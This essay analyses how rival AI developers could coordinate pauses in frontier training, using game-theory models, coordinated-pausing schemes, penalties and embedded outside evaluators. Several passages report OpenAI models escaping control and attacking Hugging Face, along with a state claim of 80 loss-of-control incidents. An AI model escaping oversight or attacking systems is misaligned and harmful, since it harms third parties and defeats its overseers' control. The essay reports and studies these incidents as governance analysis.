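When OpenAI announced its summer pause, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted it with Meta's decision to speed up. Google isn't known to have stopped training in response to either company. Google DeepMind's rules gave it no reason to stop, because their thresholds apply to its own models.

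OpenAI and Anthropic didn't coordinate their main halts either. OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models two months before Anthropic announced its delay, and had released GPT-6.2 Astra 13 days before the announcement. A few hours after Amodei published his plans, OpenAI's leaders proposed common limits on how capable AI systems should be allowed to become. According to InfoCom, OpenAI said its pause had hurt it competitively, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

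The problem remained at the end of November. More than two dozen people with knowledge of the discussions spoke to Axios, and employees of both companies said that some unreleased models were more capable and harder to control. The options under discussion included keeping future models inside the laboratories and no longer training even more advanced ones. Exame, which summarises the report, notes that neither company had decided to do either for its whole next generation of models.

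### Did the written triggers matter?

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is the best evidence that companies act on danger thresholds they set in advance. OpenAI restricted work on the model, though it had attacked nobody, because its test results came close to a level the company had defined more than a year earlier. Without that definition, executives would have had to justify holding back a valuable model on the basis of a general worry. But OpenAI was already tightening its security after the Hugging Face incident, and it might have applied the rule less strictly otherwise.

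Companies have stopped more work because of incidents than because of test scores. Both of OpenAI's broad training pauses followed escapes. Its framework based its main requirements on capability levels, so it had no clear rule for how much work to stop after an escape. Incidents are also late signals of danger. Axios reports that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the July attack but didn't stop in time. A rule that required a pause at such signs might have spared Hugging Face, but it would also have caused more interruptions.

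It is also unclear how consistently OpenAI responds to incidents. California sued the company in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face incident was just one of 80 that showed a loss of control, and accused OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety. OpenAI publicly tied broad training pauses to only two incidents. Some of the others may have been minor, and OpenAI may have found some only in the review it began after July, which led it to notify more than 100 organisations. Without a published rule about which incidents require a pause, outsiders can't tell whether the company was sensible or lenient.

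Companies' discretion mattered most in deciding when to resume work. OpenAI judged for itself when its repairs were good enough, and the September escape suggests that it restarted too early in August. It has since agreed to give four outside organisations access to its models and systems, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. That should make a premature restart easier to notice, but the evaluators only assess and report, and OpenAI still decides when to restart.

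These cases settle a question left open by Anthropic's abandoned promise: a leading developer will sometimes stop alone for a few weeks, at real sacrifice, when it has a definite problem to fix. OpenAI paused twice in three months and still released a Critical model in September and another in November. No developer has yet had to choose between pausing for many months and keeping its lead over a rival.

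## What kind of collective action problem is a joint pause?

OpenAI stopped alone for a few weeks at a time, but no group of rivals has yet tried to stop together for longer. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the difficulty as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all of them cooperated, but each thinks it is in its own interest not to (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). This description covers two different situations. A company may do best by racing whatever its rivals do, or it may be glad to pause if it can be sure that they will too.

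### Two games with the same four outcomes

Suppose two companies each choose whether to pause or race. One of them faces four possible outcomes:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This company pauses** | *a* | *b* |
| **This company races** | *c* | *d* |

Each letter stands for how good the outcome is for this company, counting profit, danger and anything else it cares about.

If *c* > *a* > *d* > *b*, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose *a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 12 and *d* = 4. If the rival pauses, a company gets 12 by racing and 10 by pausing. If the rival races, it gets 4 by racing and 0 by pausing. Each company therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 4. If both paused, each would get 10. Trust doesn't help, because a company that is certain its rival will pause still does better by racing.

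If *a* > *c* > *d* > *b*, the companies are in an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. Lowering *c* from 12 to 8, with the other numbers unchanged, gives this ordering. Each company now prefers to pause if it expects its rival to pause, but still prefers to race if it expects its rival to race. A joint pause and a joint race are both stable, meaning that neither company gains by changing its choice alone.

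Racing can happen in both games, so the fact that companies are racing doesn't show which one they are in. Their leaders' statements are slight evidence for the assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from January 2026 in which someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that as well. But an executive gives up nothing by saying this when no one is offering such a pause.

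### What decides which game it is

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon, researchers at the think tank RAND, derive an exact condition for a prisoner's dilemma between two countries developing AI that can replace human thought in most work. Each country chooses a careful or an accelerated pace, and exactly one gets there first. Accelerating against a careful rival improves a country's chance of being first but also creates a risk that harms both. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the extra chance of winning, multiplied by how much better it is to be first than second, exceeds the shared harm.

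Suppose acceleration raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, and being first is worth 100 more than being second. Accelerating then gives a country an expected gain of 20. If the expected shared harm is 15, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is 25, each would rather be careful as long as the other is careful too.

In this model, racing is always the best reply to racing. Once one country has accelerated, both bear the harm anyway, so the other may as well improve its chance of winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses similar reasoning to conclude that the shared catastrophe cancels out when each side compares its options, so each chooses based on its fear of being beaten. But the harm cancels out only if somebody is going to race in any case, so a company whose rival would pause if it paused still has to weigh the harm.

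*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, gives a simple danger threshold for pausing a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Let *W* be the value of winning safely and *H* the harm of a disaster, both compared with nobody building superintelligence. If a rival has paused, racing is worse than pausing too when the chance of disaster is above *W* / (*W* + *H*). This threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is 9 times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The harm of losing the race doesn't affect the threshold, because nobody loses if both sides pause.

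*H* includes only harm that the decision-maker takes into account, so the kind of danger matters. An executive would suffer like everybody else if an uncontrollable AI system killed or overpowered humanity, but if criminals used a model for a wave of cyberattacks, most of the harm would fall on strangers. For the same two companies, the fear of losing control is therefore more likely to produce an assurance game, while misuse probably leaves them closer to a prisoner's dilemma unless courts or regulators make them pay for the damage.

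Several researchers have argued that governments face an assurance game. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who wants the United States to race because superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage should also expect the race to risk war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. They call the result a trust dilemma. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts from competition between the United States and China and finds that including risks that build up over time in the analysis could create conditions for cooperation.

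Pausing can also be a company's better choice even if its rival races, but only if each racing company adds its own danger. In the earlier example of four companies that each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, one company's pause cut the total risk from 18.5% to 14.3%. To pause for that reason alone, the company would have to consider a catastrophe about 23 times as bad as losing its place in the race. Some executives may well think a catastrophe would be that bad, but most also seem to believe that their own models are the safest.

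Repetition can make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. If the companies play the first set of numbers repeatedly, and each responds to the other's racing by racing in every later round, a company that breaks the pause gets 12 once and then 4 per round instead of 10. Keeping the pause is better if the chance of another round is always more than 25%. Abraham and colleagues model a game that ends when the decisive AI system arrives, which could happen in any round. They find that cooperation is easier to sustain when the arrival is unlikely in any one round and careful development earns a decent return in the meantime. A company that expects its models to start improving themselves within a year therefore has less reason to fear punishment in later rounds.

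### Mistrust

In an assurance game, a company has to judge how likely its rivals are to pause. Let *q* be the chance that all of them do, and suppose that a single racer is enough to spoil the pause. Pausing is then worth *aq* + *b*(1 − *q*), and racing is worth *cq* + *d*(1 − *q*). Pausing is at least as good when

*q* ≥ (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)).

With *a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 8 and *d* = 4, this comes to 4/6, or two-thirds. The company needs to be fairly confident, because it loses 4 if it pauses while somebody races and gains only 2 if the pause works.

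Suppose each company has four rivals and thinks each one is 90% likely to pause, independently of the others. The chance that all four pause is then 0.9⁴, or 65.6%, just below the 66.7% required. Every company therefore races, even though it thinks each rival will very probably pause.

| Number of rivals | Chance that all pause if each is 90% likely to | How likely each must be to pause |
|---|---|---|
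| 1 | 90% | 67% |
| 2 | 81% | 82% |
| 4 | 66% | 90.4% |
| 8 | 43% | 95% |

A pause among three companies can therefore survive doubts that would cause a pause among nine to fail. The calculation is too pessimistic, though, for two reasons. First, companies watch one another and would tend to move together. If the four rivals always made the same choice, the chance that they all pause would be 90%. Second, a company that kept racing wouldn't undermine the pause much if it were a year behind.

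Verification can make rivals more likely to pause, and it can limit what a company loses by trusting one that cheats. With the numbers used here, the second effect matters more. If outside inspection raises each rival's reliability from 90% to 95%, the chance that all four pause rises to 81%. If inspection catches cheating quickly, a company that paused can resume work before it has lost much. If this raises *b* from 0 to 3, the required chance that all four pause falls from two-thirds to one-third, and each rival needs to be only 76% likely to pause.

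Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list five things that make companies more likely to cooperate, each matching one part of the formula: more confidence in one another (a higher *q*), more to gain from cooperating together (a higher *a*), less to lose from cooperating alone (a higher *b*), less to gain from exploiting the others' restraint (a lower *c*), and more to lose if everyone races (a lower *d*). Because of the last factor, bad news about AI can make a pause more likely, provided everybody hears it.

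Two economists have studied what happens when companies can change speed as they go along. In the game described by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed speed *g*, where 1 is the fastest that either of two companies can develop AI. If the leading company's model gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster may happen at any moment and end both companies' profits. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate *β*. What happens depends on the danger the companies would run by racing:

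- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), they cannot sustain a slower pace, because either would gain by racing.
- Between that level and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and racing by both is not.

In one of the paper's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, which puts the two boundaries at 0.5 and 1. If safety research advanced at 0.9 of full speed, the boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so pacing would become possible at a fifth of the danger. This is because a company gives up less growth by keeping to the speed of safety research when that research is faster.

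The example also shows that a company can be right to race in the middle range. Against a rival that will never slow down, a leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races at once, so racing is better, though only by 1.5%. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, the leader does better by slowing down.

These results assume that each company can see the other's progress, but companies have internal models that outsiders learn about months later. A company that secretly races during this lag builds a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag. If *g* is 0.5 and the lag is six months, the lead is three months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle range, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. They suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer, could shorten the lag.

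Faster detection isn't always better, however. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, considers companies that can stop only once and for good. Each fears its rival may be a reckless type that never stops, so each would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. In one example, each company gives its rival about an 8% chance of being rational, and that is enough trust only because the danger is very high. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the companies can agree to stop at the same moment, because waiting for confirmation would be too dangerous. If the news takes less than about 0.56 units, a company can risk stopping first, since a rational rival will soon follow. Between those values, waiting is safe enough to be tempting but going first is still too risky, so both race until disaster.

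A real pause would be less fragile than this, because companies can restart and so have less to lose by going first. The players in these models also calculate perfectly. In the repeated race game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the unsafe choice always gives a higher payoff within a round, but it gradually adds to a company's own risk. Language models playing the companies tended towards extreme policies, while people varied much more. A company's rivals are run by people, so it can't safely assume that they will all follow a formula.

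### How much caution a lead can buy

Even without an agreement, a company may be careful if it is far enough ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows the extent of this effect in one of the first formal models of an AI race. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI system. That system succeeds with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

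A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much each team minds a rival's win. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead of the second team by *D* and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. A team's safety is also its chance of success, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *D* to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. The second team stays behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *D*/*e*, or full safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1.

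With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses safety of 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. If enmity falls to 0.25 and the lead stays the same, the leader chooses safety of 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. A smaller lead would reduce safety and make disaster more likely. This is a reason to worry about close races even when every team would prefer to be careful.

The paper also compares what happens when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. The chances of disaster in the table follow from the paper's formulas when capabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

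| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every case shown, except when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

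Armstrong and colleagues say in their abstract that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, but their results are more mixed. It is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But with enmity of 0.5, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than for each to know only its own.

This can be reconciled with the finding that transparency helps companies keep to a common pace, because the two models concern different information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how close the race is and then make a single choice, with no chance to respond to what the others do. A coalition needs to know whether its members are keeping their word, and it can respond if they aren't. Inspectors could in principle confirm that a company has stopped a training run without telling its rivals how good the model is.

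Several of the assumptions look doubtful now. One is that the race ends with the first AI system, but real companies release one model after another and can change course. Another is that only the winner can cause a disaster, but OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face when no company had won the race. A third is that each increase in safety slows a team down by the same amount, but some safeguards barely affect training. These objections probably weaken the percentages more than the result about leads.

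*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the result about the number of companies with a newer model, in which companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, and both the pace and the risk go up. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

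In the model, giving each company more money and computing power always speeds up the race, but it may also make the race safer when there are few companies, because each can do more safety work. If one company can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach, its competitors should slow down as well. In the argument about Anthropic's old promise, Karnofsky expected rivals to treat a pause as an opportunity. The model suggests that he could be wrong, but only about a commitment that rivals believe.

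### Free-riding

A company free-rides when it keeps racing while benefiting from the safety that other companies' restraint creates. Verification does not solve this problem, since a company may leave the pause precisely because it is sure that the others will continue it.

The economist Scott Barrett studied the same problem among countries in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). There is no world government to make countries cut pollution, so a treaty lasts only if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett found that such treaties tend to have few members when cooperation would achieve a lot, and that treaties with many members tend to achieve little more than countries would have achieved without them.

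A simple version of this kind of model shows why. Suppose there are ten AI companies, and each unit of restraint by any of them is worth 1 to every company because it makes the world safer. A company that restrains itself by *r* units loses *r*²/2. Acting alone, it stops at 1 unit, because it would lose more than it gained from any further restraint. A coalition of *k* companies counts the benefit to all its members, so each member restrains itself by *k* units.

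| Members out of 10 | Value to a member of staying | Value to it of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

Without a coalition, each company gets 9.5. If all ten join, each gets 50, but any one of them could leave and get 81.5 while the other nine stay in. Members keep leaving until only three remain. A fourth company wouldn't join, because it gets 15.5 outside and would get 14 inside.

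AI companies have an even stronger reason to stay out, since an outsider also wins customers from the companies that paused. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and three of them could account for most of the frontier work. The model also assumes that the remaining members keep restraining themselves, though somewhat less, after somebody leaves. If they all started racing again instead, the deserter would get 9.5 rather than 81.5, and a coalition of ten would be stable. That threat is hard to believe, because the remaining nine would be much better off not carrying it out.

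The small-coalition result also depends on the payoffs. In an assurance game, a company would rather pause with everyone else than race while the others pause, so it has no reason to leave a complete coalition. The difficulty is getting everyone to join at the start.

### Disagreement about the danger

Companies disagree about how dangerous AI is, although the calculations so far assume they agree. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, have put the chance of AI causing a disaster at 10% or more. Altman has said only that it is "not zero", and Hassabis that it is "probably non-negligible".

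Suppose three chief executives all consider disaster nine times as bad as winning is good, so each prefers a joint pause if they think the chance of disaster is above 10%. Their estimates are 20%, 12% and 3%. The third races whatever the others do. The first two would like to pause, but they race as well because they know the third won't pause. The least worried company decides the outcome, even though the other two are in an assurance game and trust each other completely.

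People can also agree on the chance of disaster but disagree about what is at stake. A commenter on the post points out that an executive who expects AI to cure ageing may see winning as the difference between dying and living for a very long time. For that person, *W* is enormous and the threshold is much higher.

The companies need evidence about danger that all of them accept. Inspectors who confirm that a training run has stopped don't help with this, because nobody is accusing anyone of cheating. Abraham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the United States and China. In their model, the two countries have the same information and the same view of the risks, and cooperation can be stable if they judge that the risks exceed the advantage of being first. METR and Anthropic couldn't agree on whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold, so rivals with much less access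 than METR had may find it even harder to agree.

Companies also have reasons to misstate their beliefs. A company that is behind can call the danger exaggerated to gain time to catch up, while a leader may exaggerate the danger if a pause would protect its position. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies' calls for industry-wide rules need not be motivated by public spirit, because common limits can relieve the pressure on them to sacrifice safety. Such calls can still be honest, but rivals will discount them.

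### Who bears the losses

Even companies that trust one another and agree about the danger may disagree about what kind of pause to have. Suppose one company leads another by three months. If both stop all frontier training for six weeks, the leader keeps its lead and the follower loses six weeks in which it might have caught up. If they instead agree not to exceed the leader's current level for six months, the follower reaches that level halfway through and the lead disappears. Leaders will prefer the first arrangement and followers the second.

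In the stable pattern that Fudenberg and Koh describe in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leading company holds back while the follower races at full speed, and the two keep a common pace only after they are level. The leader accepts this because it fears disaster more than it values its lead. But if safety research is too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it races permanently. A coalition formed late may therefore be unable to get the leader to join.

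In other circumstances the follower is the one that refuses. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries that either race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if they win, or take the greatest possible care. In the situation they call Subversion, the leader is careful and the follower races. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning if both are careful, and the winner takes everything. With one of the paper's settings for technological uncertainty, its formulas imply that the leader will be careful even against a racing rival if disaster is at least 0.27 times as bad as winning is good. The follower will match the leader's care only if disaster is at least 1.81 times as bad. The follower would probably lose if both were careful, so it has much less to lose by racing.

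These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. In the model, countries choose only once, and a country that "pauses" can still win, unlike a company that has halted its training. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. But the reasoning also applies to companies. A company in fifth place may see a dangerous shortcut as its only chance of reaching the front, so a promise to preserve everyone's position offers it very little.

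Danger-triggered pauses sharpen this conflict because the leader usually reaches a threshold first. If each company has to stop only when its own model reaches the threshold, a follower may be able to copy the leader's safeguards by then and avoid stopping at all. The leader is then penalised for finding the problem first. If all the companies must stop when one model fails, as in *Coordinated Pausing*, the follower has to stop work because of a danger its own models don't yet pose.

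## By what means could developers bind themselves to one another?

Rival developers could bind themselves to a joint pause by contract, by putting up money that they lose if they break their word, or by letting a shared auditor tell all of them when to stop. All of these methods need somebody who can check that a company has stopped. In autumn 2026, Anthropic began to give outsiders roughly the access needed for such checks. OpenAI promised the same but has so far given less.

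### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published *Coordinated Pausing* in September 2023. Their scheme has five steps: testing, a pause by the developer whose model fails, a matching pause by the others, an investigation, and a restart.

Besides pausing training, the first developer stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar ones that customers already use, and stops publishing related research. The other developers do the same with their own similar models. Members can't publish the weights of frontier models, because they couldn't restrict access to them later. The safety threshold for restarting might need to be stricter than the danger threshold that started the pause, with harder and more varied tests.

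The four versions of the scheme differ in who does what:

| Version | Who tests | Who tells the other developers | What makes them comply | Who decides on the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Developers publish their results | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The developer whose model failed | Penalties in a contract | The developers together |
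| Mutual auditor | One shared auditor | The auditor | Monitoring by the auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An outside auditor | A regulator | Fines | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett prefer every other version to voluntary pausing and think the law should eventually require pauses. Until then, they favour the shared auditor, partly because it can pass on a warning without the companies discussing their plans with each other, which may make it easier to comply with competition law.

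"Coordinated Pausing" cites a survey of 51 experts, in which 98% at least somewhat agreed that developers should test for dangerous capabilities, and 93% that developers should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous ones. But respondents did not have to define "sufficiently", and the paper's scheme doesn't define it either. The scheme also leaves open which models count as similar. Models could be compared by architecture, size, training data or computing power, and these measures can give different results. If OpenAI had sent out a warning about Astra in August 2026, Anthropic would have had no agreed way to tell which of its own models to stop.

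One objection to the scheme is that there will never be a single auditor, because auditing is profitable and each developer will look for a lenient firm. This has partly come true, since Anthropic and OpenAI have each chosen several evaluators and negotiated different terms with them. But METR has worked inside both companies, and for its early-2026 review of four developers it saw the unedited reasoning of their most capable internal models. That made METR fairly close to a shared auditor, though it had no power to stop any of them.

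An auditor that did have this power could face lawsuits from clients over lost profits. METR's *Updates* reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic took in more than that every day in the first half of 2026. A nonprofit of METR's size could not survive such a lawsuit, so the members would have to agree in advance not to sue over honest mistakes.

Another objection is that companies will keep improving their methods on small models during a pause, then apply all the improvements at once when it ends. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's illustration of normal progress, six weeks of improvement raises efficiency by about 13% and six months raises it by 73%. The objection is therefore serious only for long pauses, though it gets stronger if AI agents speed up the research.

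Companies might also trigger a pause for commercial advantage. *Coordinated Pausing* suggests open testing and whistleblower protection as remedies. An auditor that repeats the failed test before warning anyone would probably be more effective.

### Promises that depend on other promises

In a conditional commitment, a company promises to pause if named others verifiably do the same. This removes the fear of being the only one to stop, but the wording matters. If four companies each promise to pause once the other three have paused, none of them ever has to pause. They would stop together if each instead promised to pause on a fixed date, provided that all four had signed by then. Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors is closer to the first kind of promise, because it applies only after those competitors have contained the risk.

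The members also have to choose how many signatures bring the agreement into force. Suppose each of four companies is 90% likely to sign, independently of the others. There is then a 66% chance that all four sign and a 95% chance that at least three do. A minimum of three therefore makes a pause much more likely, but each company may hope to be the one that stays out. Requiring all four removes that temptation but gives the least worried company a veto. That requirement is also weaker than it looks, because if one company leaves, the other three can sign a new agreement without it.

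### Penalties and escrow

A contract lets members punish a company that breaks the pause, but it can rarely force the company to pause, because courts in many countries are more willing to award money than to make a company do what it promised. *Coordinated Pausing* therefore suggests large penalties tied to revenue.

Let *G* be what a company gains by secretly carrying on, *p* the chance that somebody proves the breach, and *F* the penalty. Cheating loses money on average if *pF* is greater than *G*, so the penalty has to exceed *G*/*p*. If cheating is worth $3 billion, a little more than a month of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026, and the chance of proof is 60%, the penalty has to exceed $5 billion. Better inspection that raises the chance to 90% lowers this to $3.3 billion.

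The members could put the money in escrow, so that a neutral party holds it from the start and nobody has to collect it later from an unwilling company. Five billion dollars is about 4% of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in mid-2026, though a smaller developer might struggle to raise it. Forfeited money should go to something like safety research, because the other members would have a reason to make false accusations if they received it.

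No penalty will deter a company that expects to build superintelligence first and thinks this is worth more than any sum of money. The other members may also be unwilling to enforce the contract, especially if they want to resume work themselves. An industry body could enforce it instead. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could make pausing a condition of membership. Expelling a member is much easier than suing it, but an expelled company loses little except its reputation.

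### Duties to notify and to assist

A duty to notify is a lighter obligation, under which a company promises to report dangerous results or incidents within a set time and the others decide what to do. But a company can report only what it has noticed. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face, and found out only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. On 27 June, more than three weeks before the company disclosed the attack, OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that they didn't need to stop it.

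In its Charter, a statement of founding principles, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Such a clause could end a race without an agreement between developers, because the company that is behind drops out, which also removes most of the leader's reason to hurry.

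The promise in OpenAI's Charter is too vague for a rival to rely on. To act on it, OpenAI would have to decide that a competitor such as Anthropic was both ahead and trustworthy, and its executives would have strong reasons to conclude otherwise. The agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025 require the company to adopt the Charter, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain was still asking whether OpenAI stood by the promise and what it had done to prepare to keep it.

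The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent has more practical power, because it can halt the release of a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that the company hadn't resisted. But its members work part-time, and there is no public evidence that they have their own staff to help them oversee the company.

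### Pressure from outside the agreement

Coalition members also depend on people who never signed the agreement. Employees can refuse to work on a forbidden project or report it. Job candidates have some influence too, although thezvi worries that they praise whichever practice they think an employer wants to hear about. Business customers could require their AI suppliers to belong to the coalition, and insurers could refuse to cover damage caused by a model that should have been paused. That threat matters only to companies that need the insurance, and the richest developers might bear the loss themselves.

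Investors could push for or against a pause. They might threaten to withdraw their money from a company that pauses, but if all the leading developers pause together, investors have nowhere better to put it.

Suppliers of computing power have the strongest position because they can cut off developers' access to the machines. *Coordinated Pausing* suggests that cloud companies could write a pause into their terms of service. They might lose little money, since a contract like Anthropic's with Amazon obliges the customer to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. But the contract would have to allow the interruption, because otherwise cutting off a customer might be a breach that frees the customer from paying. Some suppliers also have their own AI models or own shares in a developer, so they aren't neutral.

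### What a verifier has to see

A company that says it has paused could be training a model under another name, improving an old one with reinforcement learning, or using a finished model to speed up its research. Tests of released products would reveal none of this. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model couldn't have caught it. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

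**Computing records** are the best evidence about large training runs. Suppose a frontier run needs 100,000 chips for 60 days, or 6 million chip-days. A company with a million chips has 60 million chip-days during a 60-day pause, so it could hide the whole run by misreporting a tenth of its use. An inspector therefore needs records that account for well over 90% of the chip-days, preferably from the cloud supplier as well as the developer.

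Pretraining is relatively easy to recognise because thousands of chips exchange data constantly for weeks. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because the model spends much of the time producing answers, just as it does for customers. An inspector could compare the computing power a company says it uses to serve customers with the amount of text it bills them for. If the company says half its chips are serving customers but the bills account for only a third, it would have to explain the difference.

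**Model fingerprints** show whether the model in use is the one the auditor tested. A program can calculate a short code, called a hash, from a model's weights, and the hash changes if anyone alters even one of them. The auditor records the hash and the cloud supplier checks it later. This would have helped with GPT-4, because the version that outsiders tested differed from the one OpenAI released. But developers update their models often, and every update changes the hash. An auditor can also put a secret set of questions to both versions and compare the answers. This method still works after small updates, but it gives weaker evidence that the models are the same.

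**Whistleblowers** can reveal what a company intends and what it leaves out of its records. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) calls for much stronger whistleblower protection, so that the public can trust companies to follow their own policies on unreleased models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi notes that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information while working with outside evaluators, and thinks the firings could discourage others from speaking.

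**Embedded evaluators** can combine these kinds of evidence, because they see the systems and know the people. Amodei called them the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as an employee, and Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Both companies then sought considerable control over what the evaluators could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The table compares the terms they reached with those of an earlier pilot at OpenAI.

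| Evaluator and developer | People and time | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August | Two people for three weeks | Escorts on site, and devices that never left the premises | A broad summary only, and no right to disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six people | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
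| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | Six people for four months | Agreed questions and models, and only staff whom OpenAI has approved | OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo can explain how they affect its findings |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Six weeks | A handful of models and selected tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI only uses internally |

METR's access at Anthropic comes close to the promise. METR's researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The researchers aren't allowed to see model architecture, which could hamper some alignment research but shouldn't stop an evaluator from finding out whether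 a training run is under way.

METR is the only evaluator at this level. Anthropic plans two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its permission to publish. Anthropic also pays one evaluator, Faculty, which belongs to the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing such ties. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free access to their models.

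OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro, they can see some of what OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. This is more than outside testers usually get, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. METR's task is also narrower than it had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

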